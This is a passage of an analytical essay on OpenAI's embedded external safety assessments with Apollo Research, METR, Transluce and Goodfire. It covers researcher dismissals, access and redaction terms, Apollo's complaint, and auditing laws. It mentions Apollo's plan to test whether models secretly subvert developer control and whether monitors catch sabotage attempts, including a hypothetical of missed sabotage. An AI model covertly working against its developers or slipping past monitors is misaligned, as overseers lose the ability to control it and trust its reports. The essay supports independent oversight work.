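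Korbak and Balesni did not deny talking to outsiders but denied going beyond what their jobs required, so the dispute is about where the limit lay. Their point that OpenAI was still writing its policies helps their case, because staff cannot break a rule that nobody has written, but it also means they cannot cite a written permission. OpenAI has the messages and policies that would settle the question, and outsiders do not.

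The public evidence therefore does not establish that OpenAI was punishing the three for their views, because a company that had discovered a real leak would also have investigated and dismissed people at about this time. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers and was always likely to interpret the firings that way.

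### What reviewers learn from staff

The researchers were most worried about the colleagues they had left behind. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired by October, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. This argument applies even if the dismissals were fair, because firing people under a rule that nobody can state may frighten staff as much as firing them unfairly.

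Frightened staff are a problem for outside reviewers, who can rarely tell from files alone what is missing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The academics at Meta learned of the network data they had missed only because a company researcher mentioned it.

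Reviewers can lose much of this source quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten employees know of a serious flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to the reviewer. The reviewer then has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, the reviewer's chance falls to 40%, and if it cuts each employee's chance to 2%, the reviewer's falls to 18%. For a flaw that only three people know about, the corresponding figures are 27%, 14% and 6%.

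Fear among staff thus lowers *d*, the reviewer's chance of finding a flaw, even if the reviewer is completely candid. The reviewer may not notice, because employees who are afraid to report a problem are as quiet as those who have none to report. Employees also risk more than most reviewers do, since they can lose their salary and their career at the company for speaking out of turn.

The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would at least tell employees what they may do, but rules that allowed them to say very little could end most of their conversations with those organisations.

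### Four agreements

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length and size | Publication |
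|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal about problems in training | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
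| METR | Whether OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produced misbehaviour that its tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first of two planned assessments | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, plus selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |

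METR may choose what to look for and how, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, which can also teach it to cheat, so the largest run is a sensible place to look. METR's second assessment, which would test the monitors that watch OpenAI's models, was only a preliminary agreement when OpenAI announced it.

Goodfire is the least like a reviewer. Its staff will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models, which may do a lot of good but give the public little information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that the firm wants to stay independent, but a reviewer that the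 sponsor might still offer to buy has an unusually large *V*.

Transluce has described its terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says it takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report each request and OpenAI's answer.

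The agreement stops Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because the risks of internal use were one of Apollo Research's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access and redactions to it. This gives the findings one reader with some authority over the company, although David Beim's report on the New York Fed reached its president in full and led to little change.

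### Redaction and attestation

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can therefore have damaging evidence removed, as long as the reason is confidentiality.

Suppose Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors had missed a third of an unreleased model's sabotage attempts. OpenAI could not remove the finding just because it made the company look bad. But it could ask Apollo to cut the figure and the description of the monitors, and Apollo would then publish only the conclusion that the monitors had missed some attempts. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or its reputation. The main protection against misuse of the rule is that Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and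 readers' ability to judge them.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless Apollo can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees repeat rumours and misremember, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before the public reads it. Employees' remarks are still useful as leads. If someone tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. The rule is most harmful when something leaves no record Apollo can see, such as a manager's spoken instruction to hurry a safety test.

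Readers learn little from a refused attestation. If 70% of what employees say is true, and OpenAI confirms half of the true statements and none of the false ones, it would confirm 35 of every 100 statements and refuse 65. Of those 65, 35 would be true, so a refused statement would be only slightly more likely to be true than false. Readers may also not learn what the statement was, so they would know mainly that Apollo's account was incomplete.

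The procedure may also discourage people from talking. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has disclosed a particular fact. It may be able to guess who, because it approved in advance the employees Apollo may talk to freely. According to NPR, if anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who remembers the October dismissals could raise a concern only with OpenAI's knowledge.

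In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR interviewed staff privately to check the company's answers, whereas under attestation the company checks what the staff have said.

### Less than an employee sees

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. This is the strongest evidence that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, because Transluce had just signed an agreement with OpenAI and had reason to be polite. Von Arx observed that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. In his view, embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access rather than being hired for a specific job.

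In their October letter, Korbak and his two colleagues had warned OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for narrowing auditors' access. The November terms are consistent with that warning, but they do not prove that this was OpenAI's motive, since Altman may have promised more than his lawyers and security staff would ever have accepted. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, gave METR much broader access in October, so it had found the risk tolerable.

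OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that the field had no standards yet for embedded evaluation. The company expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce says the two sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

Mowshowitz argued that the program deserved both praise and criticism. OpenAI had admitted the assessors voluntarily and had picked credible partners for useful investigations. But he noted that the company presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

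OpenAI's earlier terms are the best argument for accepting partial access. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published a year earlier, explained that OpenAI reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts required written approval before any publication. They classed the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an assessor could not have told readers what the restrictions were.

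METR (2025) gives an example from that period, a review of how OpenAI had estimated the worst-case dangers of a model it was about to make freely available. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its danger thresholds. To discuss OpenAI's response, METR compared the published paper with an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit, and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI responded to criticism.

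Apollo can now publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. Readers who are told that *d* is low can allow for it.

The argument against accepting scoped access is that a respected reviewer's name can give a company more credibility than a narrow review deserves. Primack and von Hippel called this the adviser's dilemma. On 30 September, Apollo Research warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with scoped access, trusting that it could tell the public if the scope proved too small.

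### Apollo's complaint

It did so within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he called an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still going on.

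The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Chen spoke of initial access and OpenAI may have planned to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. Meinke complained that the company treated this part as the whole. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers add that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

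Apollo's plan makes it easy to see why. It meant to test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence from one part of one model's training could support the first claim only for that part. It would be almost no help in assessing the third claim, which requires records of what the models did when OpenAI's own staff used them.

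The complaint is good evidence that Apollo had not become deferential, since it criticised its sponsor in public with most of the four months still to run. Chen's reply treated a disclosure about the limits of the work as a negotiating tactic, which could discourage other organisations from speaking up. As of 5 December the talks were continuing.

### What auditing proposals and laws ask

All of these terms came from private negotiation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed fixed independence standards for auditors of AI companies, covering auditors' finances, registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods (the required wait between working for a company and auditing it). OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

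The four agreements show why both would be useful. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, which dismissed him weeks before it signed with Apollo. Nothing suggests this affected either side's conduct, but a reader of Apollo's reports should know about his history, and a public register would record it. A register could also list offers to buy an assessor, which a cooling-off period for individuals would not cover. However, strict cooling-off rules would exclude some of the few people with the right expertise.

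Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That is one level above the best practice of early 2026. Transluce's pilot seems closer to the lowest level, because OpenAI decides which tests and transcripts Transluce's staff may see. Apollo's might reach the second level if OpenAI provided everything in its November description, but would fall well short with the access Meinke described.

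A more modest proposal is to standardise what evaluators disclose about their working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every assessor did the same, readers could compare the conditions of different reviews without reading the contracts. Standard disclosure would not give assessors more access, but it might embarrass the company that offers the worst conditions.

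The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as an established reference model, or if they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The commitment covers tests of the model, so a company can meet it without letting anyone study its procedures from the inside.

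California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and it gives evaluators no right to see internal records or publish their findings.

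The Act also bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators, so an OpenAI researcher who took the same concern to METR or Apollo would have to rely on the company's own rules about talking to outsiders, which Korbak and his colleagues asked it to write down.
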